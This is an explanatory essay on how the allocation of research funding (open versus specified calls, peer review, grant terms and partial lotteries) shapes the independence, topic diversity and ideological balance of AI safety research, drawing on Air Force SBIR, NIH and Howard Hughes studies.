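# How the funding of AI safety research affects its independence and diversity

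## How research money is allocated, and what it can change

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. Whoever pays for the salaries, computing and offices this work needs also decides who can apply for money, which questions qualify and who judges the proposals. A funder's rules for making these decisions are its allocation model.

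The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds announced in August 2026, accepts applications from anyone at any time, so researchers can propose their own questions. One small team decides which applications to fund. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or time and that gave rise to much of AI safety philanthropy. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for.

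Funders can invite proposals through an open call, in which the researcher chooses the problem, or a specified call, in which the funder names the problems it will pay for. EA Funds runs an open call. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, issued a specified call in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which listed 21 research areas. The foundation planned to spend roughly $40 million on them in five months. It starred its eight favourites and marked three other areas with a dagger, including conceptual work on what risks powerful AI poses. It warned that the bar for those three was high and advised applicants who had a choice to go elsewhere. The foundation acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its own evaluators knew, and denied that it ranked what mattered most.

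Philanthropists have paid for much of AI safety research. The departing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, recalls in *Closing the LTFF* that few others made grants in the area when the fund began in 2017. This may partly reflect a general difficulty with new fields. Azoulay and Li (2022) point out in *Scientific Grant Funding* that a field can lack money because it has made little progress, and make little progress because it lacks money, so somebody has to fund it before there is much to show. Private donors could do that. Coefficient Giving, now the dominant one, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. AI companies also employ their own safety researchers, and governments have recently begun to issue calls for research proposals.

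### Five choices behind "open" and "directed"

A funder can make five separate choices about how to allocate research money. Arguments about funding often combine them into a single scale, from broad and open to narrow and directed.

One way funders differ is in who may apply. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, accepts applications year-round from individuals, teams and companies anywhere in the world, but only in four focus areas, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also gives grants, considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. It says on its page *Grantmaking* that it cannot evaluate more.

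Either the funder or the researchers can choose the research question. Azoulay and Li contrast the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mostly lets medical researchers propose their own projects, with ARPA-E, an American energy research agency that identifies a gap, designs a programme around it and then solicits proposals. They favour ARPA-E's approach when a funder can specify the output it wants, and the NIH's when it cannot tell which areas are promising. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes a similar trade-off, in which researchers know better what is feasible but their proposals may fit the funder's aims less closely. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) notes that funding earmarked for set topics has grown over recent decades, and warns that this shift could make research less influential. The warning is an inference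 from how teams' experience relates to the impact of their papers, and honorary authorship makes the measure of experience less reliable.

After choosing a topic, a funder must still decide how to select projects. Expert reviewers favour applicants from their own fields but also know much more about them, and Azoulay and Li conclude that a funder should weigh the bias against the knowledge rather than try to remove every conflict of interest. If a funder averages reviewers' scores, one hostile reviewer can block an unusual proposal. The proposal may survive if the funder instead lets any one reviewer champion it, as venture capital firms often do with young companies.

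Funding concentration is the extent to which a field's money comes from a few sources. Two simple measures are the largest funder's share and the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. Four equal funders give an index of 0.25. If one of them provides 70 per cent and the rest 10 per cent each, it rises to 0.52. Both measures depend on what counts as an independent source. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a fund announced in 2026 whose initial money comes from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Tallinn already finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Measured concentration falls if the new fund counts as a separate source, but it may not change if the fund's money is attributed to its original donors.

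Finally, a grant's terms set how long it runs, what earns a renewal, and who controls publication. Most American life-science laboratories depend on NIH grants that come up for renewal every three to five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, gives its investigators five years and treats the first renewal leniently. Azoulay and Li report that these investigators produced very highly cited papers at a higher rate than a matched group of NIH grantees, but also more papers that hardly anyone cited, as one would expect of people taking risks. Longer grants may not be enough on their own, since Carnehl and colleagues cite survey evidence that they encouraged riskier projects only among professors with long-term job security. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates that an allocation with more guaranteed funding would raise the total time researchers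 spend on research by about a quarter. An agreement may leave publication wholly to the researcher, give the sponsor a period of review, or give the sponsor a veto.

These choices come in many combinations. The NIH is a single source of money with 178 standing review panels. The Transformative AI Fund lets anyone apply with their own ideas, but in effect has a single judge. Open Philanthropy chose the topics for its call, but encouraged people who had barely thought about them to apply. FAR.AI's programme had one source of money, a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and did not take open applications. Many donors can also rely on the same few judges. The recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars, most of it waiting on a "tiny number" of advisers. A researcher turned down by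 one of those advisers may be judged by the same adviser when applying to another donor.

### Three things that money can change

Critical independence is a researcher's practical ability to reach and publish conclusions that the funder would dislike. A contractual right to publish may not secure this ability if researchers know that their next grant depends on the funder's goodwill. One way to measure critical independence is to compare the renewal rate of grantees who have published something their funder disliked with that of similar grantees who have not. This comparison doesn't capture papers that researchers were afraid to write.

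Topic diversity, the range of problems and methods that a field pursues, is usually measured by entropy. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each topic's share of the field's projects, and dividing it by the natural logarithm of the number of topics gives a score between 0 and 1. Four equal topics score 1, while four topics with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent score 0.68. The calculation has to cover the whole field, because a field's projects can each be varied and still cover few topics between them. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) found this pattern among proposals funded by the education divisions of the US National Science Foundation. The graduate division had the most diverse individual proposals but comparatively few topics overall, while the undergraduate division had the least diverse proposals and the most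 topics.

Ideological balance is the spread of political and moral outlooks among the people who get funded and in their conclusions. One could observe it by asking a funder's grantees and the wider field the same question, such as whether governments should halt the training of the most powerful AI models, and comparing the spread of answers.

Topic diversity, ideological balance and researchers' freedom to criticise can change separately. If a funder adds ten topics to its list but fills all of them from one fellowship programme whose graduates share a moral outlook, topic diversity rises while ideological balance falls. The reverse happens if it pays opponents and supporters of a training halt to study only that proposal. Giving one large laboratory an unconditional ten-year grant, instead of funding twenty small ones, would make the recipients freer to criticise but could narrow the range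 of work. Topic diversity can also stay steady while funding becomes harder to get. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research system with language models as the scientists. When the supply of grants did not grow with demand, fewer of the simulated researchers obtained funding, while topic entropy hardly moved (0.69 to 0.71). Simulated scientists are weak evidence about real ones, but the arithmetic would work the same way for people.

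### Four routes of influence

Most people who hear that a sponsor has influenced research picture direct control of the results. For example, a company pays for a test of its product, the test goes badly, and the company uses a veto in the contract to block publication or has the researcher rewrite the findings.

Selection works earlier, when funders choose whom to support. For many years, NIH money for Alzheimer's disease went mainly to research on one hypothesis, that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid kill neurons. Azoulay and Li write that this came at the expense of work on inflammation, oxidative stress and another protein, tau. Drug candidates based on amyloid then failed repeatedly. The field would have tilted towards amyloid even if the scientists who favoured that hypothesis were entirely sincere. Drug companies can benefit from a version of this called industrial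 selection, in which a company funds honest researchers whose existing methods tend to produce results that favour it.

Funding also draws researchers into a field. In 1958 the NIH set up a review panel for genetics, whose members organised symposia and codified the field's methods. Within 20 years, applications in genetics had grown about tenfold. Some of that growth would surely have happened anyway, since the science was advancing fast. Established researchers are also hard to move to new topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated from NIH data that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to work on even marginally different topics. Azoulay and Li infer that funders who want to build a new area would do better to target younger scientists. If that is right, funding should draw people most strongly into a young field with many newcomers, which describes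 AI safety fairly well.

Funders can influence research without making any decision, because researchers guess what a funder will like and adjust their work. Galileo named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici family and then secured the backing of Cosimo de' Medici. Scientists who lived on patronage often had to favour topics that their patron found tasteful or prestigious. Modern grants exert a milder form of this pressure. *Matching Researchers to Funding Calls* (2026) observes that funders have priorities that researchers must meet or adapt to, and laboratories that depend on renewals have reason to choose safe projects. Open Philanthropy told applicants in its call for proposals that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its own account of the dangers. The request is reasonable, but it also gives researchers who doubt that account reason to expect that their proposals may be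 less welcome.

Carnehl and colleagues describe a model that makes the mechanism more exact. Suppose a grant is worth 1 and applying takes effort worth c. A researcher applies only if she thinks her chance of success is greater than c. The effort can be substantial, as astronomers in one survey spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal. In the model, chances differ because researchers differ in merit, but the same condition holds if they differ because of the funder's tastes. Say that c is 0.10, and that a critic of the funder's approach would have a 12 per cent chance before a neutral panel but thinks she has a 6 per cent chance with this funder. She does not apply, so the funder has no record of her, even though she may have been wrong about its tastes.

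Of the routes by which funding can affect research, only direct control requires misconduct. Burying or rewriting a finding because the sponsor dislikes it breaks the rule that results should not depend on who paid for them, even if the contract permits it. Selection, attraction and anticipation can operate even when every researcher reports exactly what she found and every evaluator backs the work she thinks best. Disclosure rules and guaranteed publication rights therefore protect well against direct control but poorly against the other routes.

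### Telling selection from influence

Funders choose people whose work they find convincing, and they find work convincing partly because they agree with it, so grantees may share a funder's view even if its grants didn't influence them. Suppose that 80 per cent of a funder's grantees share its view of AI risk, compared with 50 per cent of other researchers in the field. This 30-point gap combines the change that the grants caused in the grantees' views with the difference that would have existed without any grants. If 75 per cent of the grantees already held the view before they applied, the grants can account for only about 5 points of the gap, assuming that opinions would otherwise have stayed the same.

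The same problem affects any judgement of what a grant achieved. Azoulay and Li imagine a scientist who, two years after an award, has trained three graduate students and published ten more articles. The grant's effect can't be inferred from that record alone, because a scientist good enough to win might have done nearly as well without it. Measuring the effect requires a comparison group of similar scientists who didn't receive the grant. Myers found one at the NIH. As he explains in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a London School of Economics blog article, he compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget constraints. Winners published more, and their work moved closer to the aims of the targeted programme, but both effects faded after four to five years. This is causal evidence that money can change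 what scientists study, and that an ordinary grant may not change it for long.

Evidence of this kind must cover rejected applicants as well as funded ones. EA Funds plans quarterly reports on what it funds and why, which will help outsiders assess its taste but will not show what happened to similar applicants it rejected. Most evidence about AI safety funding is similarly descriptive, and can show that grantees and funders agree but seldom why they do.

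Even if research found that grants change nobody's opinion, funding could still shift the balance of views in a field by affecting who stays in it. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers split evenly between two views, a funder supports 40 people on one side, and half of all the unfunded researchers leave. The favoured side keeps its 40 grantees and 5 others, while the other side keeps 25. The favoured view's share of the field rises from 50 to 64 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

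## Open and specified calls: the US Air Force and biomedical research

From 2018, the US Air Force ran open and specified calls side by side in a small-business research programme, and it has records of both winning and losing applicants. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to estimate how each kind of award affected the firms that won it. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2025.

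### Two kinds of call at the Air Force

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme in 1982 to support small technology firms. A first award pays a firm to show that an idea could work, and a larger second award pays for a prototype. The Air Force traditionally specified in great detail what it wanted. In one call, it sought a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added an open call, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

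Officials worried that the programme had come to support "SBIR mills", firms that won repeated awards but seldom produced anything the military could use. They also thought large defence contractors had become less inventive. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same researchers, these contractors produced about 15 per cent more innovation than comparable firms in 1976, and between 15 and 40 per cent less in 2019. The measure is patents weighted by how often later patents cite them.

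Both kinds of proposal went through the same review. Government evaluators independently scored each proposal's technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force then funded proposals in order of total score, from the highest down, until the money ran out.

Suppose that a call attracts twelve proposals and has money for three. The proposals in third and fourth place may be almost equally good, but only one of them wins. The budget sets the line between them, and no single evaluator can control which side of it a firm lands on, so firms just above and just below should be alike on average in everything except the award. If the firms just above the line do better afterwards, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, Howell and colleagues estimated

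Y = α + β₁ · Award + β₂ · (Award × Open) + controls.

Y is 1 if the firm later obtained, say, a patent, and 0 if it did not. Award is 1 for winners, and Open is 1 for firms in an open call. The controls account for a firm's rank and the competition it entered, and firms near the line get more weight. The effect of winning is β₁ for a specified award and β₁ + β₂ for an open one. Howell and colleagues found no suspicious bunching of firms just above the line, and no jump there in 11 characteristics of the firms when they applied.

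Their main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. They followed these firms until January 2023. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Share of all applicants | Effect of a specified award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
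| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| Two or more further small-business awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

The defence contracts matter most to the Air Force, because the military can't use a technology from the programme without one. They measure adoption imperfectly, since a later contract may be for a different technology from the one originally proposed. Open awards had larger effects than specified ones, even though they paid about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine. Howell and colleagues think that a firm with a successful open project could show investors that a very large customer was interested. The weapons company Anduril won its first US government contract through the open call in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in later military contracts.

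Specified awards mainly helped firms win more of the same awards. This effect is only weakly significant in the main sample, but it also appears in 14,743 proposals from 2003 to 2016, where winning one award raised a firm's chance of winning another by nearly 6 percentage points. The open programme may have avoided this dependence only because it was new.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The 20-point gap between open and specified awards in later defence contracts has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 39 points. Nearly 9 of those points come from the negative estimate for specified awards, which could easily be due to chance. The sample also included only six open competitions, against 328 specified ones. In a working paper last revised in 2023, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021) used a wider sample and estimated the effect of an open award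 on venture capital at 6 points, about half the later figure. The published introduction describes the venture capital effect as 178 per cent of the average, but the estimates in the table imply about 130 per cent.

Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid special employee of the Defense Department to do the research. The Small Business Technology Council, a trade group and also an interested party, objected in its comments (SBTC, 2022) that an early draft did not compare the new approach with the traditional programme. The published version makes that comparison throughout.

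### Whether the applicants explain the difference

About 20 per cent of the firms that answered the open call were in the San Francisco Bay Area, greater Boston or New York, against 12 per cent of those that answered specified calls. Nearly 10 per cent already had venture capital, against 2 per cent, and fewer had held a defence contract. Women owned 11 per cent of the open-call firms and members of minorities 13 per cent, compared with about 16 and 17 per cent of the specified-call firms. The open call therefore brought in newcomers to defence, many of whom were already well connected in the technology industry. A funder that wants a wider range of people can't assume that an open call will attract them.

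Comparing winners with losers in the same competition controls for the advantage such firms would have had without an award. But an award of any kind might help a start-up more than an established supplier. If that were the whole explanation, the Air Force could have achieved the same results by keeping its specified calls and advertising them in Silicon Valley.

To test this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to specified calls before they applied to the open one. Winning an open award still raised these firms' chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points and their chance of a highly original patent by 11. The effect on venture capital was about 6 points and could have been due to chance after they controlled for firm size, age and technology. In the main sample, the advantage of open awards in defence contracts was clearest among older firms, which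 is hard to reconcile with the start-up explanation, but their advantage in venture capital was clearest among younger firms. In the researchers' most cautious calculation, unmeasured differences between applicants could account for about half of the gap in contracts and investment.

They also compared specified calls with one another. For each call, they converted the proposals' abstracts into vectors, measured each vector's similarity to the call's average, and took the standard deviation of these similarities. A higher standard deviation means applicants interpreted the call in more varied ways. Open calls averaged 0.65 and specified calls 0.21. Among the specified calls, winning increased patenting by 7 points more in the broadest third than in the rest, or by 6 points more with controls.

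A funder may therefore benefit from loosening a call while keeping its topic. The US Department of Energy words its small-business calls more broadly, with titles such as "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies". The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) cites a study by Howell in which certain winners of Energy Department awards were nearly twice as likely to raise venture capital as firms that narrowly missed out. The Energy Department's programme also had more newcomers among its winners, so the wording of its calls may not explain this result.

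The study measures variety only among proposals within a single call. The 328 specified calls, each on a narrow subject, could together have covered as wide a range of topics as the six open ones. The study shows that open awards made individual firms more inventive, but not whether they increased topic diversity across the programme.

### Freedom to change the question

Even a grant from an open call may hold researchers to the question they first proposed. NIH project grants have deliverables set in advance, whereas the Howard Hughes Medical Institute lets its investigators change topic, funds them for five-year terms and is lenient at the first renewal. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists under the two arrangements.

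The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses outstanding scientists, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would mostly measure how well it selects people. The researchers therefore compared 73 life scientists whom it appointed between 1993 and 1995 with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the NIH. They followed the work of the 73 through 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a repost of a news article.

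Their matching method, propensity-score weighting, first estimates the probability p that a scientist with a given record would receive an appointment. A common version then gives each scientist without an appointment a weight of p/(1 − p), which makes the comparison group resemble the appointees. For example, the weight is 1 for a scientist with a 50 per cent chance of an appointment and 1/9 for one with a 10 per cent chance.

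The researchers combined this with a comparison of changes over time. Suppose appointees went from three highly cited papers in the five years before appointment to six in the five years after, while the weighted comparison group went from two to three. The estimated effect would be (6 − 3) − (3 − 2), or two papers, which excludes the appointees' initial lead of one paper.

Azoulay and colleagues found that Howard Hughes investigators moved towards new lines of inquiry and produced more highly cited papers. Azoulay and Li report that the investigators also produced more barely cited papers. This helps to identify the cause, because if Howard Hughes had merely picked better scientists, one would expect fewer failures.

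Matching can only use recorded information, but a selection committee may know about a promising unpublished result or notice that a scientist is about to turn to a new topic. The change of direction would then have begun before the appointment, and comparing changes over time would not remove the bias. The study also can't separate the effects of long terms, leniency and freedom to change topic, because the scientists received all three together. A funder that copied only one of them might not get the same result. The 73 scientists also had excellent records before they received any of this freedom.

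### The price of changing direction

Specified calls can redirect a field only if researchers respond to them. Myers studied calls in which the NIH set aside money, usually $2–3 million, for a narrow topic, and asked how much money it takes to make a scientist change direction. He first needed a measure of how far a scientist would have to move from their current work.

He compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine also uses. The online appendix to Myers gives the similarity of two documents, a and b, as

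Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼ,ₐ · wⱼ,ᵦ, where wⱼ,ₓ = λⱼ,ₓ · √(1/fⱼ).

x stands for either document, fⱼ is how common topic j is across all documents, and λⱼ,ₓ depends on how often the topic comes up in document x. Each shared topic adds λⱼ,ₐ · λⱼ,ᵦ / fⱼ to the score. If one topic is a hundred times rarer than another, sharing it adds a hundred times as much, other things being equal. Two papers on the Zika virus therefore score much higher than two papers that have only the use of blood samples in common.

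Myers then modelled the decision to apply. He assumed that a scientist applies if the money she can expect, given the size of the fund and the number of competitors, outweighs the effort of applying and adjusting her work. Observing who entered which competitions let him infer how much extra money made up for a given loss of similarity.

Myers's example is a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A typical next project for her would be testing a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer to her past work would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. The estimates imply that the NIH would have to quadruple her expected funding to make her as willing to do the typical project as the closer one. In a 2018 draft, he put the cost of such a move at an extra $1 million a year, which implies a rise from about $330,000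 to $1.33 million. Since expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it, a funder could also quadruple it by raising her chance from 10 to 40 per cent.

Larger changes in research focus require more money. In an article for LSE, Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change her work by 30 per cent, far more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. He knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let a laboratory change its focus.

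Scientists who answer a specified call are therefore mostly those who already worked on something close to its topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to the topic raised scientists' chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. The size of the fund had much less effect on whether they applied.

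Specified calls may still be worth the money despite these results. In the published paper, Myers concludes that the scientists who pursued targeted grants appeared to be more productive, and that this may more than make up for the cost of attracting them. His draft judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about the same.

### The case for naming the problem

An open call can only fund what people propose. If a problem is unfashionable, or needs skills that few researchers have, a funder could run open calls for years without receiving a good proposal to work on it. NIH staff told Myers that they used specified calls to fill gaps where they had no active grants. He also quotes Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, who said his institute used specified calls to open up neglected fields and to support risky work that might fare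 badly with ordinary peer reviewers, who are often cautious about novelty. Insel also cited coordination, since some programmes need several projects that fit together, which independent applicants are unlikely to produce by chance.

The case for specified calls is stronger when results are needed urgently. During the Second World War, the US government's Committee on Medical Research mainly funded work aimed at solving specific problems quickly. The results included mass production of penicillin, blood substitutes and treatments for malaria. The military need was clear, and an early answer was far more useful than a late one. However, nobody ran a parallel open programme for comparison, and wartime science had other advantages, such as researchers who were unusually willing to drop their existing work.

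The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the American military, lets programme managers decide much of what it funds. These are technical experts who join for a few years, identify a problem, design a programme around it and choose the teams. They can add money when a project goes well and stop it when it doesn't. In principle this avoids a weakness of the Air Force's specified calls, since a manager can set the goal, leave the method to the researchers and revise the plan as results come in. It also gives a great deal of weight to one person's judgement. Britain's ARIA has adopted a similar model.

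The evidence for DARPA's approach consists largely of its successes. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes DARPA's first use of a flexible type of contract, which paid $4 million to a start-up working with the semiconductor gallium arsenide. The firm later designed a microchip that was extremely fast for its time. Examples like this show that the approach can work, but evaluating it would also require knowing about its failures and what the same firms would have done without DARPA. DARPA also uses open solicitations, so its record doesn't reflect specified calls alone.

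Specified calls also have a political drawback. Congress regularly asks the NIH for research on particular diseases. Myers cites evidence that these diseases often appear in the agency's calls and that lobbying by disease advocates drives many of the requests. The same evidence links this lobbying to how much harm a disease does and how promising the science is, so the influence may sometimes be useful. NIH staff can also weaken it by broadening calls. When Congress asked for work on Zika, the call that included a Zika vaccine also covered a long list of other pathogens.

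These arguments support Azoulay and Li's view that the choice between open and specified calls depends on what the funder knows. If the funder misjudges which problems matter, a specified call directs every applicant to the wrong problems, and none of them can propose better ones.

### What carries over to AI safety

Like the Air Force, AI safety funders are unsure what useful work is possible, which is a reason to keep some money open to unexpected proposals. Coefficient Giving's list of 21 research areas left applicants to design their own projects, so it is closer to the Air Force's broader specified calls than to the most detailed ones, which named a product. Winning did more for innovation in the broader calls.

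The effects of the Air Force programme would probably not be as large in AI safety research, because they depended on firms having something to sell. Many firms adapted a product they were already developing for private customers, and a small award could lead to a large contract. A tool for monitoring AI systems might also find buyers. A paper showing that a popular safety method cannot work would attract no investment and lead to no patent. It would count as a failure by the measures in the Air Force study, although it might reduce risk more than the monitoring tool.

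Myers's estimates come from established biomedical scientists, whose specialised equipment can cost more than $100,000 apiece, so newcomers to AI safety should need less money to change topics. His finding that calls attract researchers whose work is already close to the topic probably matters more in a small field. If only 20 researchers have the skills for a neglected problem and all already work on AI safety, a specified call moves them from one safety problem to another, and whether that helps depends on the work they give up.

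The Howard Hughes model would suit the few AI safety researchers with long records, but it is harder to use for newcomers because a funder that promises years of freedom needs some basis for trust. Long grants also appeal less to a funder that expects dangerous AI systems within a few years, although a field that needs a small number of very good ideas should be willing to pay for many failures.

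None of these studies measured critical independence. A start-up that sells drones has little reason to publish criticism of Air Force policy, and a biologist's findings about a protein rarely reflect badly on the NIH. AI safety researchers, however, may conclude that their funder has misjudged the risk, or that a company it supports should stop what it is doing. The closest evidence is that some Air Force firms repeatedly won specified awards. Howell and colleagues measured these repeat awards but did not examine whether the firms withheld criticism.

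A funder of AI safety research could adapt the Air Force method by comparing how many applicants just above and just below its award line later published conclusions it disliked. The comparison would need many applicants. With 2,283 firms, the estimated gap between open and specified awards in later defence contracts had a standard error of nearly 10 points. With 200 applicants and otherwise similar data, the standard error would be about 32 points, so the comparison could miss even a very large effect on researchers' willingness to criticise.

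## Peer review and grant lotteries

Whether a call is open or specified, someone has to choose among the proposals. Most public research funders ask other researchers to score them. A few now use reviewers only to remove weak proposals, then choose at random among some or all of the rest, which is called a partial lottery.

### How a panel reaches a decision

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an early draft of a later article, describes how NIH review panels worked in the years Li studied. Each panel had 15 to 30 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. It met three times a year and considered 40 to 80 applications each time. Up to three members read each application closely and scored its significance, innovation, approach, investigator and institution. The panel rejected the weakest third to half without discussion. It discussed each of the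 others, then every member voted anonymously on a scale from 1.0 (best) to 5.0, and the average became the application's score. The NIH then funded applications in order of score until the money ran out, with very few exceptions.

Averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. Suppose five reviewers each give two proposals a score out of 10. The first gets 7 from everyone. The second gets 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2, which average 6.8. The first proposal wins, although three of the five reviewers preferred the second.

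Discussion can make reviewers harsher. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. A funder can avoid this problem by not seeking a joint verdict. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, for example, each evaluator values the applicants separately.

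### What reviewers do with novel and familiar work

Panels may also favour familiar work because individual reviewers do. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested this at an American medical school that was inviting short research proposals on endocrine disease. The study's 142 reviewers were researchers at the school, only some of whom worked on the disease. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150 on a scale from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. Reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

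Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The researchers measured closeness by comparing the keywords of each proposal with those of each reviewer's papers. In their preferred estimate, scores were about 0.9 points higher for the most distant pairing than for the closest, with a standard error of 0.33. The result is causal because reviewers were assigned at random.

On its own, this finding undermines the idea that experts protect their own specialities. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. The effect grew steadily with closeness, whereas one would expect it to be especially strong for the closest proposals if reviewers had been marking down their rivals. The effect was also much the same for senior and junior reviewers.

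Novel proposals fared badly for a different reason. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. In a straight-line fit, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, with a standard error of 0.64, but the true pattern is curved. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

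This second result is less secure because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. It rests on 689 scores, and the researchers could control for the proposal's topic and length and the author's publication record. They could not rule out that highly novel ideas are worse on average. Even if they are, a funder might want to support some of them because a few could be large successes, and reviewers can't express that in a ranking by average score.

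Li's study of the NIH found a bias in the opposite direction, towards reviewers' own areas. She linked almost 100,000 applications to the panels that judged them. She counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would not separate favouritism from quality. Li therefore compared applicants who were reviewed at the same meeting and cited by the same total number of panel members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent and temporary members had similar qualifications, but the permanent ones had more influence.

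Li also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. NIH applicants often propose work that they have nearly finished, and they publish it even if they don't get the grant. She matched the titles of applications to papers that came out too soon after the review meeting for the grant to have affected them, and counted the citations those papers received.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as if the application's quality had been a quarter of a standard deviation higher. But panels were better at telling strong applications from weak ones when a permanent member knew the area. Li estimated that if panels had treated these applicants as strangers, the quality of funded research would have fallen by 2 to 3 per cent. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more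 cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. Li added in an interview for the American Economic Association, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that the bias could still discourage newcomers from entering a field that looks like a club.

The two studies are compatible. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and argued their case in a meeting, while the medical school's reviewers saw anonymous text and never met. A specialist may find more faults in a proposal from her own area and still believe the area deserves more money. If so, hiding names would not be enough to protect topic diversity, because reviewers would still see the subject of each proposal. The choice of panel members matters more than anonymity.

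### How a partial lottery works

Lotteries appeal to funders because review scores are imprecise. In the medical school experiment, differences between proposals accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation in scores. Lab Manager's *Researchers*, a trade-press article, describes an analysis of NIH grants by Casadevall and colleagues, who found that review could separate the top 20 per cent from those below the middle. Within the top 20 per cent, scores were very weak predictors of which projects would later be cited most.

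In the simplest partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals without ranking the rest, and the funder then draws from those that remain until the budget runs out. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major funder to do this, in 2013. Other funders let reviewers pick some of the winners. UKRI (2025), Britain's main public research funder, describes the typical procedure as funding the highest-ranked proposals and then drawing at random from a further group.

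The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out a statistical method for finding the proposals that its reviewers cannot tell apart. The method treats each proposal's quality as an unknown, θ, and uses the reviewers' scores to estimate the probability that one proposal is better than another. A proposal's expected rank is

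ERᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ P(θⱼ > θᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other proposals. If a proposal has two competitors, one with a 90 per cent chance of being better and one with a 40 per cent chance, its expected rank is 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.3. The method also gives each rank a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true rank. The budget sets a provisional funding line, and only proposals whose intervals overlap the line enter the draw.

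Suppose there are six proposals and money for three. The third-best has an expected rank of 3.4, so the line is at 3.4.

| Proposal | Expected rank | Credible interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1 to 2 | Funded |
| B | 2.1 | 1 to 3 | Funded |
| C | 3.4 | 2 to 5 | Enters the draw |
| D | 3.8 | 2 to 5 | Enters the draw |
| E | 4.6 | 3 to 6 | Enters the draw |
| F | 5.9 | 5 to 6 | Rejected |

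C, D and E enter a lottery for the one remaining grant, each with a one-in-three chance. Under an ordinary ranking, C would have received it, even though the scores are not precise enough to show that C is better than D or E.

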